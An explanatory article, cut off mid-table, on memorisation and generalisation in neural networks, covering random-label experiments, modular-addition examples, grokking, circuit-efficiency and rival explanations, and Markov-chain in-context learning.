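# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks as a continuum, and how synthetic tasks measure it

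## What memorising and generalising mean, and what a synthetic task adds

A neural network can reach right answers by memorising or by generalising. It memorises when it stores the cases in its training data one by one, and it generalises when it computes something that also holds for cases outside those data. Many networks do some of each, and recent work often treats the two as ends of a spectrum. One example is *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of language models that write code.

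Placing a network on that range is hard when the data are photographs or web text, because nobody can write down the rule behind them. Much of the research therefore uses synthetic tasks, where the experimenter generates the data from a rule or distribution they chose, and so knows the right answer to every possible input.

### Weights, loss and held-out data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or codes for words. In each of several layers, it multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, and it then outputs a score for each possible answer. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses.

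To train a network, a program runs a batch of examples through it, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far off. The program then uses an algorithm called backpropagation to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent. Training usually takes many epochs, where an epoch is one full pass through the training data.

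Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 right answers out of 50 has an accuracy of 80%. The loss is more detailed. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If that probability rises from 1% to 40% while some wrong answer stays at 45%, accuracy does not change, but the loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 0.9. A change in a network can therefore look abrupt or gradual depending on whether the experimenter plots accuracy or loss.

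People train networks to handle new cases. To measure how well a network does this, experimenters divide their data into a training set and a test set, as Google's *peril of overfitting*, a lesson for beginners, recommends. The network learns only from the training set, and its held-out accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give formal definitions in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A model's true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh case from the same source as the training data. Its empirical error is the share of training cases it gets wrong. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A network with a low empirical error and a high true risk overfits, and a model too simple to do well on either set underfits.

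Weight decay is a common way to reduce overfitting. At every update, the training program multiplies each weight by a factor slightly below 1 before making the usual step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to lower the loss. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* writes the factor as 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.999, and a weight that the usual steps leave unchanged halves in about 700 updates.

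### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory ties good generalisation to limited capacity, meaning a limit on how many arbitrary patterns a class of models can fit. It gives no guarantee that a model able to fit any pattern will generalise. By the mid-2010s, large image-recognition networks were generalising well despite their size, and a natural explanation was that something in their design kept them from fitting arbitrary patterns.

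Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that supposition in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced the training labels with random ones, so that no rule connected pictures to labels. Then they trained the same networks on both sets of labels. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both. Its held-out accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has well over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and its held-out accuracy was 0.11%. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the random labels,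 and training on them took longer only by a small constant factor.

So we cannot tell from a perfect score on the training set which kind of solution a network has found. Nor can we tell from the network's design, which was the same in both runs. Weight decay made little difference. Without data augmentation, Inception scored 86.03% on the test set with decay and 85.75% without it, and most of the networks could fit random labels with decay switched on, though AlexNet could not. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 images that comes to roughly 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the Inception network had. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find suitable weights, but the random-label experiment shows that it can.

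They also tested intermediate cases, corrupting each label with a probability that they raised in steps from 0 to 1. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, while held-out error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. In the middle of that range, a single network learns whatever signal remains in the labels and memorises the rest.

It is still unclear why the networks generalise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, concludes that bounds that depend only on the architecture are usually too weak to be informative. A popular explanation is that training favours simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical theory had a theorem linking generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, while the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of single models and have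 no such theorem.

A recent follow-up complicates the picture of a memorising network as a lookup table. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty networks on the same random labels, each from different random starting weights. All twenty made the same predictions on the training images. On unseen images, their predictions grew more confident but differed from one another, and accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on true labels made largely the same predictions on unseen images too. A memorising network's prediction on a new image therefore depends on its starting weights, which is evidence against the idea that it returns the label of the nearest stored image by some measure of nearness common to all such networks.

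Attri and Guth also counted how often a network had to see each example before it classified 95% of the training set correctly. If the network stored each example independently, this count would not depend on the size of the training set. Instead, it fell as the training set grew, following a + b/n for n examples, where the limit a was 34.7 presentations for random labels and 10.3 for true ones. For random labels, their fit implies nearly 60 presentations per example for a sixteenth of CIFAR10 and about 36 for the whole. The experiments cover one family of networks on one image collection, and the cause is unknown, so "lookup table" is still a usable description of what such a network achieves, though it is probably too simple a description of how the network works internally.

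### An example: addition modulo 10

Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 7 + 8 gives 5 rather than 15. Suppose an experimenter picks 30 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits at random for training and holds out the other 70. The table below shows the average held-out results to expect from three networks that all have a perfect training score. The loss column assumes that each network spreads its probability evenly over the answers it cannot rule out.

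| What the network does | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up stored pairs, guesses on the rest | 100% | 10% (7 of 70) | 2.30 |
| Looks up stored pairs, and computes whether any answer is odd or even | 100% | 20% (14 of 70) | 1.61 |
| Adds and keeps the last digit | 100% | 100% (70 of 70) | 0 |

The network in the top row has a memorising solution, which scores at chance on new cases. The bottom row shows the general rule, the procedure that generated the data. A heuristic falls between the two and is a rule of thumb that is right on some new inputs but not all. The odd/even heuristic works because two odd or two even numbers have an even sum, and subtracting 10 keeps it even. This leaves five of the ten possible answers, so guessing among them scores 20%. A network that computed the remainder after division by 5 would have two answers left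 and would score 50%. A network that computed the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 would have the exact answer, so a heuristic can also be part of the rule.

Trained networks do contain such pieces. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, further trained the language model GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of the held-out sums right. Given 15 and 93, one of the model's layers raised the scores of all even numbers. Other parts worked with remainders after division by 5 and 10, and others only estimated the size of the sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular addition itself tend to learn periodic patterns whose frequency divides the modulus, as the odd/even pattern does for 10. Often a network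 had just one such pattern, alongside others whose frequency did not divide the modulus.

A held-out score alone does not identify the solution a network has learned. A network that applied the full rule to one unseen pair in nine and guessed on the rest would also score 20%, but more than half of its mistakes would be odd where the answer is even or the reverse, and the odd/even network never makes that kind of mistake. The split between the sets also needs care. If 3 + 8 is among the training pairs and 8 + 3 is among the held-out ones, a lookup table that ignores the order of the digits will answer the second correctly. With 30 random training pairs, such a table would score about 35% without doing any addition, well above the odd/even heuristic.

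### What the experimenter gains

The most obvious gain is that the experimenter knows the rule, and so knows where to look inside the network as well as how to mark its answers. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network on strings of thirty 1s and 0s to decide whether the number of 1s among the first three digits was odd. The other 27 digits were irrelevant. A network that relies on them must be storing training strings, so the size of the weights attached to those digits is a direct sign of memorising. Researchers can't check a photograph classifier this way, because they don't know which pixels should be irrelevant.

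A synthetic task can also be small enough to test a network on every unseen case. For addition modulo 10, the 70 held-out pairs are all the unseen cases, so the held-out accuracy is exact, whereas a test set of photographs gives only an estimate. Pearce and colleagues' modular addition task, with modulus 67, has 4,489 pairs, which is still few enough to run them all. There are more than a billion of their thirty-digit strings, too many to run in practice, but the experimenter can compute the answer for any of them and generate as many new test cases as needed.

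The experimenter also controls how many examples the training set contains and how many of them break the rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, set the share of exceptions with a parameter, ε. Each input is a list of random numbers. With probability 1 − ε its label, +1 or −1, follows a fixed rule, and with probability ε the label is chosen by a coin toss, making it a "fact" that the network can only memorise. The experimenter records which labels are random but doesn't give the network this information.

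For some synthetic tasks, we can calculate the best possible accuracy and compare a network's score with it. In Farné and colleagues' model, a fraction ε of the labels are set by coin toss. Half of these match the rule by chance, so a fraction ε/2 of all labels contradict it. No predictor can therefore average better than 1 − ε/2 on new labels made the same way. With ε = 0.2, the limit is 90%, and a network that reaches it can't do better on new cases. On a natural dataset, the limit is usually unknown, so we can't tell how much a network that scores 90% could still improve.

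A drawback of synthetic tasks is that a rule simple enough to write down is unlike most of what a large language model learns from text.

### Why the gap between training and held-out accuracy is a poor ruler

The generalisation gap measures memorisation reasonably well in the modulo-10 example. The gap is 90 percentage points for the lookup table, 80 with the odd/even heuristic and zero for the rule. The measure works here because no stored pair appears in the held-out set.

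In language, the things a network has to memorise recur. The blog post *The generalization phase diagram* uses French verbs as an example. Regular verbs follow an ending rule, while irregular verbs have their own forms, which a learner must memorise. Any sizeable body of French text has both kinds, and a random split puts them into the training set and the held-out set in about the same proportion. Suppose a fifth of the verbs in running text are irregular. A network that has learned the rule and memorised every irregular form will nearly always be right on both sets, so the gap between its training and held-out accuracy is about zero, even though a fifth of its right answers come from memory. A network that has learned only the rule is right about 80% of the time on both sets, so its gap is also about zero. The gap therefore doesn't measure the difference in how much the two networks have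 memorised.

The gap between training and test performance reflects stored information that doesn't help outside the training set. It doesn't measure how good a network is in absolute terms, because an untrained network that guesses on every case has no gap either.

Farné and colleagues, who use the English pairs jump/jumped and go/went, get round the difficulty by recording which training labels were set by coin toss. They compute two error rates. The memorisation error is the share of coin-toss labels in the training set that the network fails to return. The generalisation error is its rate of mistakes on new inputs when the rule alone determines the right answer. A network can do well on both, on one or on neither. The training data are identical to data from a rule with random noise in the labels, a set-up that statisticians have studied for decades. The only difference is that the experimenter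 has a record from which to measure the two errors.

### Three things that may lie on a continuum

When researchers place memorising and generalising on a continuum, they do not always mean a continuum of the same thing.

Some people who describe memorisation and generalisation as a continuum mean that training examples differ in how much they need to be memorised. A network can classify a photograph of a robin by the features it shares with many other birds in the collection. A penguin is the standard hard case. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* uses this example and adds that storing the penguin separately may protect the general rule, since changing the rule to include penguins could spoil it for the other birds. Other examples fall between the robin and the penguin, and researchers have devised scores that place individual examples on this scale.

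Others mean the components of a network, called circuits, each of which carries out one identifiable computation. *The generalization phase diagram* describes each circuit by its importance, which depends on how many cases it applies to, and its complexity, which is roughly the amount of machinery it needs. A circuit for regular verb endings covers thousands of verbs with one rule, while a circuit for an irregular verb covers only that verb. The least general circuits each store a single training case. A more general circuit, in this sense, gives more benefit for the same amount of machinery, so a network's circuits can be ordered by generality even if the network never changes again.

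The remaining meaning concerns how the whole network behaves during training. In Pearce and colleagues' experiment with the thirty digits, held-out accuracy stayed at chance for a long time after the network had fitted its training strings and then rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Most of the weights, however, moved smoothly from their values in the memorising solution to their values in the general one. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), language models trained on two synthetic grammars moved gradually in the opposite direction, from representations that reflect general categories to ones that reflect memorised items.

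Memorisation and generalisation can form a continuum in one sense without forming one in others. A network for addition modulo 10 could contain a lookup table and a circuit for the complete rule, with nothing in between, and training could slowly shift its output from the table to the circuit. Its behaviour would pass through every intermediate stage, although neither component is intermediate. If the training set also contained a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 9, the network would have to store that example throughout training, however far the shift had progressed. Smoothly moving weights like those that Pearce and colleagues observed are therefore evidence about the course of training, but they leave open whether the circuits or the examples come in degrees.

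## The view that two separate solutions compete

Some researchers hold that a network can contain two circuits for the same task, one that stores the training cases and one that computes the general rule. Both give the right answers on the training set, so which one controls the output depends mainly on weight decay and the number of training examples. Most of the evidence comes from grokking on modular arithmetic, where researchers know in detail how the general circuit works.

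### The delay between fitting and generalising

Power, Burda and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They wrote out full tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97 and trained a small network on part of each table. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations that contained them.

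Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 updates. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 updates and took nearly a million to match training accuracy. Held-out loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 updates, which means the network was growing more confident in wrong answers. The loss then began to fall. Results from the first 50,000 updates alone would have suggested that the network could only memorise division.

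The delay was typical for training sets close to the smallest size from which the network could generalise. With larger sets, the two accuracy curves rose more nearly together. The network never generalised on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, within the allotted training, even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried.

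### How a trained network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes once it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network fitted those pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs. It then places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

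Addition modulo 10 shows the steps on a smaller scale. In the example 7 + 8, the digits 0 to 9 sit around a circle, 36° apart.

1. The first layer turns each digit into an angle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. The digit 7 sits at 252° and becomes the pair (−0.31, −0.95). The digit 8 sits at 288° and becomes (0.31, −0.95).
2. The middle of the network combines the two pairs with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, which is the angle 180°. The angles add up to 540°, but a full turn makes no difference to a cosine or a sine, so the circle takes care of the "modulo 10".
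3. The last layer scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between the total and c. The digit 5 sits at 180°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. This step needs only fixed weights, because cos(x − z) = cos x cos z + sin x sin z, and the cosine and sine for each candidate never change.

A single circle gives the correct answer only a small lead, because the answers 4 and 6 are just 36° away from the total and score 0.81. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles. Each circle has its own frequency, which is the number of 36° steps between one digit and the next. At frequency 3, for example, each digit is 108° further round than the one before. The last layer adds the scores from all the circles.

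| Candidate answer to 7 + 8 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1.00 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.5 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −3.0 |

The right answer leads by 0.19 at frequency 1 and by 2.5 in the total, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. Frequency 5 alone gives every odd answer the same score, so it amounts to the odd/even heuristic. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such frequency. With modulus 113, the right answer scores highest on each circle alone, but by only about 0.0015. The score for c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), where P is the modulus and k runs over the frequencies that the network uses. Nanda and colleagues' main network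 used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They tested this description by removing parts of the network's computation. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. When they deleted every component of the output except those at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the deleted components had slightly worsened the predictions. When they instead blocked the ten signals that the last layer uses from the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers. They also built progress measures from the circuit, which show that it forms well before held-out accuracy rises.

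The same method appears in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in diffusion models, a type of image generator, on a version of modular addition in which the numbers are pictures. These models also turned the inputs into periodic features and combined them using the trigonometric identities.

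### Why training would favour the rule

Knowing the general circuit does not explain why a network with a perfect training score should go on to build one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace it to two opposing forces. The score that a network gives an answer, before it converts the scores into probabilities, is called a logit. Even when every training answer is right, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the right logits pull further ahead, so gradient descent keeps pushing the weights up. Weight decay pushes them down. The quantity that training minimises is

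total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × norm²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights and α sets the strength of the decay.

A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given norm. If a memorising circuit needs twice the norm of a general circuit to produce the same logits, it incurs four times the penalty. Training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and shrinking the memorising one, without changing any answers on the training set. Held-out accuracy rises once the general circuit's logits are large enough to outweigh the memorising circuit's logits for wrong answers on new cases.

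The delay also requires the general circuit to form more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues tested this by simulating two lookup tables whose strengths were set by gradient descent. One table was right on every input. The other was right on the training inputs and confidently wrong elsewhere. When the first table needed smaller weights for the same output but strengthened more slowly, the held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed larger weights than the second, the held-out loss never fell, and when the two tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay. These conditions are therefore enough to produce grokking, but the simulation can't show that real networks meet them, because the experimenters put both tables in by hand.

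The account can be tested by varying the size of the dataset. A general circuit already gets each added training example right and does not need to change. A memorising circuit has to store the new example, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits as before. Memorising should therefore require a smaller norm than the general rule when there are only a handful of examples, and a larger one when there are thousands. There is a critical dataset size in between at which both require the same norm. Networks trained on far more data than this should grok, while those trained on far less should continue to memorise.

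To measure the norm each kind of circuit needs for a given logit, Varma and colleagues trained networks likely to contain only one kind. They got memorising networks by using random labels, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiment on photographs. To get generalising networks, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output had the trigonometric form. The norm needed rose with the size of the training set in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. Both results fit the argument. However, results varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

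The memorising circuit is still poorly understood, so the claim that there are two circuits rests on a detailed description of only one. When both are present, Varma and colleagues subtract the trigonometric part from the output and attribute the remainder to memorisation. They acknowledge that this tends to overstate the general circuit's contribution. They also note that there are at least two ways to memorise an addition table, one that gives the same answer for a + b and b + a and one that does not.

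### Two predicted effects

If the balance depends on the amount of data, training on less data should push a network back from the rule to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the whole table for addition modulo 113, so that it learned the rule, and then continued training on a small part of the table. The rule already gave the right answer for every example in the smaller set, and training accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the rest of the table still fell, to near zero when the training set was small enough, an effect they called ungrokking.

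Final accuracy fell sharply once the reduced set was below a critical size, and that size was almost the same whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because the critical size depends on which circuit incurs the smaller weight penalty, and stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both. Other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave similar results. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks trained only on a subset of the old material. Their forgetting is hard to explain unless memorising the smaller dataset incurred a smaller penalty than using the rule, and it is the best evidence that the two solutions compete.

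The second effect is semi-grokking, which is partial generalisation near the critical size. The theory allows for it but doesn't require it, since training near that size might instead settle on just one of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on training sets of between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended at an intermediate accuracy long after fitting the training set, and one example levelled off at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully.

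In these runs, a network that started from random weights reached about 70% held-out accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had started with the rule settled at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the task and the type of network, these numbers of pairs should match. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical size is "oversimplified", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

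A more basic problem is that the account depends on weight decay, but grokking can happen without it, as in Power and colleagues' million-update run on division. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself favours solutions with a small norm, though less strongly than weight decay does, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. This would explain why networks take longer to generalise with less weight decay.

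### Rival explanations

The circuit efficiency account assumes that the general circuit forms slowly. A rival account tries to explain why. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can begin training in a "lazy" regime, in which it fits the data while the features computed by its inner layers stay close to their random starting values, so it behaves like a linear model on fixed features. It learns features that suit the task only later, in the "rich" regime. They expect delayed generalisation when the starting features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that training and held-out loss fall together.

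This account better explains the influence of the starting weights. *Position* (2025), which treats grokking as a symptom of poor initialisation, lists several ways out of the lazy regime, such as smaller starting weights or larger target values, and cites experiments in which they remove the delay. The account also does not need weight decay. But a shift from fixed to learned features does not obviously explain why a network that has already learned good features would lose the rule when some of its training examples are removed.

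The two explanations may be compatible. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through solutions that fit the data towards those with a smaller norm. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift. On this reading, Kumar and colleagues describe where the drift begins, and Varma and colleagues describe what causes it.

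In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also give the norm of the weights a central role, but their account does not involve separate circuits. They plotted loss against this norm. The training loss typically makes an L shape, low everywhere above a certain norm, and the held-out loss makes a U shape, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data at once, but it generalises only once its norm shrinks into that range. They used this picture to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tables. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that although the norm and the delay are correlated in many experiments, it is not clear that one causes the other.

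Other evidence suggests that delayed generalisation requires neither competing circuits nor feature learning. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between data points. Linear regression has no inner layers in which circuits could compete or features could form. Miller and colleagues propose that grokking may be possible in any model whose search for a solution balances complexity against error. The circuit-efficiency explanation would then be a special case that measures complexity by the weight norm.

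Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, asked how much data a network needs to find the rule. In their simplified network for ordinary addition, each number has a list of adjustable coordinates, and the network adds the two lists and passes the result to a decoder that outputs the answer. Suppose the network has trained on 6 + 8 but not on 5 + 9. If the coordinates of both pairs add up to the same point, the decoder will answer 14 to both. Training on examples with equal sums pushes the coordinates towards such matches, and with enough of these examples, the only arrangement that satisfies them all is a row of evenly spaced points. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a threshold of about 40% of the 55 possible sums, and their experiments matched this prediction.

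They also varied the learning rates and the weight decay and sorted the outcomes into four phases. In comprehension, the network fits the training data and generalises without much delay. In grokking, it generalises late. In memorisation, it fits the training data but does not generalise, and in confusion it does neither. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation, so an experimenter can often remove it by adjusting the settings. The theory explains the role of the training examples better than circuit efficiency does, because it derives the threshold from the equations that the examples impose. It has more trouble explaining ungrokking. Evenly spaced points also satisfy the equations from a smaller dataset, so nothing in the simplified theory would move a network away from that arrangement.

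Rounding in computer arithmetic may also explain some failures to generalise. Networks normally turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's logit leads the others by about 17, the other terms are too small to change the rounded total. The computed loss is then exactly zero and learning stalls. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse and shows that networks generalise on the usual grokking tasks if the experimenter prevents it, either by using more precise arithmetic or by replacing softmax with a gentler function. With the gentler function, the networks generalised without weight decay or any other regularisation.

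This helps to explain the conflicting reports about weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without some form of regularisation, and weight decay, among other effects, stops the logits from growing so large that training stalls. The result also shows that grokking doesn't require a shrinking norm, which counts against any version of circuit efficiency that relies on weight decay alone. But preventing the collapse only allows training to continue, so some other tendency must still move the network from the stored table to the rule.

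### Tests from 2026

Weight decay can lead to the rule only if the solutions with the smallest norm generalise. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that they do for large addition tables. They considered all the smallest-norm solutions that fit the training pairs by a fixed margin. For any fixed share of the table used for training, even the worst of these solutions approaches 100% held-out accuracy as the table grows. The proof covers the tables of all finite commutative groups, whose operations behave like addition.

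They contrasted these with random Latin squares, tables in which each symbol appears once in every row and column and which usually follow no other rule. No learner can reliably complete a large table like this from part of it. In an experiment with modulus 97, they scrambled the symbols of the addition table until its formula looked as complicated as a random table's. All 30 networks trained on scrambled addition memorised and then generalised, while 24 networks trained on the random tables ended with less than 0.14% held-out accuracy. The theorem supports the main premise of circuit efficiency for a well-defined class of tasks. However, it assumes that training ends at a minimum-norm solution and doesn't establish how long that takes.

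Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured how much weight decay networks need in practice to generalise. Transformers trained on half of the table for addition modulo 97 almost never generalised when the decay strength was well below about 0.016. Nearly all did from 0.1 upwards, and the wait for generalisation fell from 1,090 epochs at 0.1 to 83 at 2, but training collapsed at a strength of 10. Three other types of network also had thresholds, between roughly 0.014 and 0.051.

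Verma's threshold applies to runs of limited length, so it need not contradict Varma and colleagues, who found that the strength of the decay hardly affects the dataset size at which the two solutions balance once training has settled. Some of the networks below the threshold may have needed more time. However, four of Verma's 20 networks that trained for 20,000 epochs lost their ability to generalise late in the run, although neither the data nor the decay had changed. This result is harder to reconcile with circuit efficiency, because the general circuit should have stayed in place if it was the more efficient one.

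Another approach is to hinder memorising directly. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes transformers designed to remove some of the freedom a network could use to memorise, for instance by forcing it to combine the two numbers symmetrically, and reports faster generalisation on modular addition. This fits the idea that memorising hinders learning the rule. But a design that treats a + b and b + a alike also builds in part of the answer, which could speed up learning by itself.

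Most of the studies so far use few runs per setting, and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) shows why that is risky. Ootani trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on arithmetic with moduli up to 10 and counted how many runs reached 70% held-out accuracy, usually out of ten or more. For (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, no run succeeded when trained on about 8% of the table, while nearly all did when trained on 40%. Increasing weight decay raised the success rate from 20% to 90%, but too much reduced it to zero.

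The outcome of a single run could depend on rounding errors. Ootani repeated runs with the same data and starting weights but changed the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers. This reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 cases, some towards generalising and some away from it, while the overall success rate stayed about the same. Three striking effects that Ootani saw in single runs disappeared in the larger samples. The dependence on data fits the idea of a critical size. If two solutions are nearly balanced, a tiny disturbance could well decide between them.

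Two features of the study limit the support it can give to the idea of competing circuits. In the addition runs that Ootani plots, training accuracy was never far ahead of held-out accuracy, so there was hardly any delay to explain. The digits also did not form the circle that Nanda and colleagues' account would suggest, although the networks that generalised had more periodic outputs than the others. The circle may be missing because the network is small, with only 16 numbers to represent each digit.

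Two networks can also use the same method for addition but carry it out with different circuits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which covers both how a learning signal is computed for each weight and how that signal is turned into an update. With some rules, networks fitted the training set for addition modulo 31 but never generalised. Every rule that led to grokking produced the trigonometric method, but the number of neurons involved differed widely. With a standard rule, the first layer's outgoing weights were as concentrated as if 154 of its 256 neurons shared them equally. Rescaling the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron raised this figure to 254.

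The networks with 154 and 254 effective neurons had almost the same training loss, norm, and margin between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one. By Varma and colleagues' measure they are about equally efficient, so efficiency can explain why a network learns the rule but not which circuit it uses to compute it. In practice, the concentrated networks adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle, while the distributed ones were more robust to random deletion of neurons.

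Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp rise in accuracy also assumes that nothing lies between the memorising and general circuits. In some of their own runs, accuracy paused at several levels as it rose. They attribute this to a series of general circuits, each more efficient and slower to form than the last. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on tables with 64 symbols, networks learned a coarse part of the answer before the exact answer. This intermediate stage was closer to the odd/even heuristic than to either a stored table or the full rule.

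## The view that networks learn simple statistics and heuristics before the rule

On this view, a network passes through many partial solutions on its way from guessing to the rule, roughly from simple to complex. The idea predates the work on grokking. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) first produces an essentially linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and only later a more complex one. The clearest evidence comes from tasks where the experimenter can write down each partial solution in advance and check which one the network's outputs match.

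### Counting symbols, then counting pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues built such a task from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. With two symbols, A and B, two numbers define the chain: the probability that B follows A and the probability that B follows B. Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain for every training sequence, with all possible probabilities equally likely, and trained small transformers to predict each next symbol. Most of their chains had two or three symbols.

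*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the supply of chains is unlimited, so memorising them does not help here. The network has to estimate each chain's probabilities from the sequence it is given, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning.

Take the sequence A B A B A A B A B A. What comes next? One predictor ignores the sequence and gives both symbols the same probability. Another counts single symbols. It finds six As and four Bs, so it favours A. The third looks only at what has followed the current symbol, which is A. Five of the As have a successor, and it was B four times and A once, so this predictor favours B. If the current symbol has had N successors, and c of them were a particular symbol, the best estimate of that symbol's probability is

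(c + 1)/(N + k),

where k is the number of symbols. For B this gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%. The 1 and the k are there because all chains were equally likely at the start. With no observations the formula gives 1/k.

Edelman and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's output and each predictor's to see which predictor the network resembles. We can compute it as the sum of p ln(p/q) over the symbols, where p is the network's probability for a symbol and q is the predictor's. It is zero when the two agree. The last column of the table gives the divergence for an imaginary network that assigns A a probability of 58%. The exact best prediction from single-symbol counts has no simple formula, so the table uses each symbol's share of the counts instead.

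| Predictor | Next is A | Next is B | Divergence from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 50% | 50% | 0.013 |
| Single-symbol counts | 60% | 40% | 0.001 |
| Pair counts | 29% | 71% | 0.188 |

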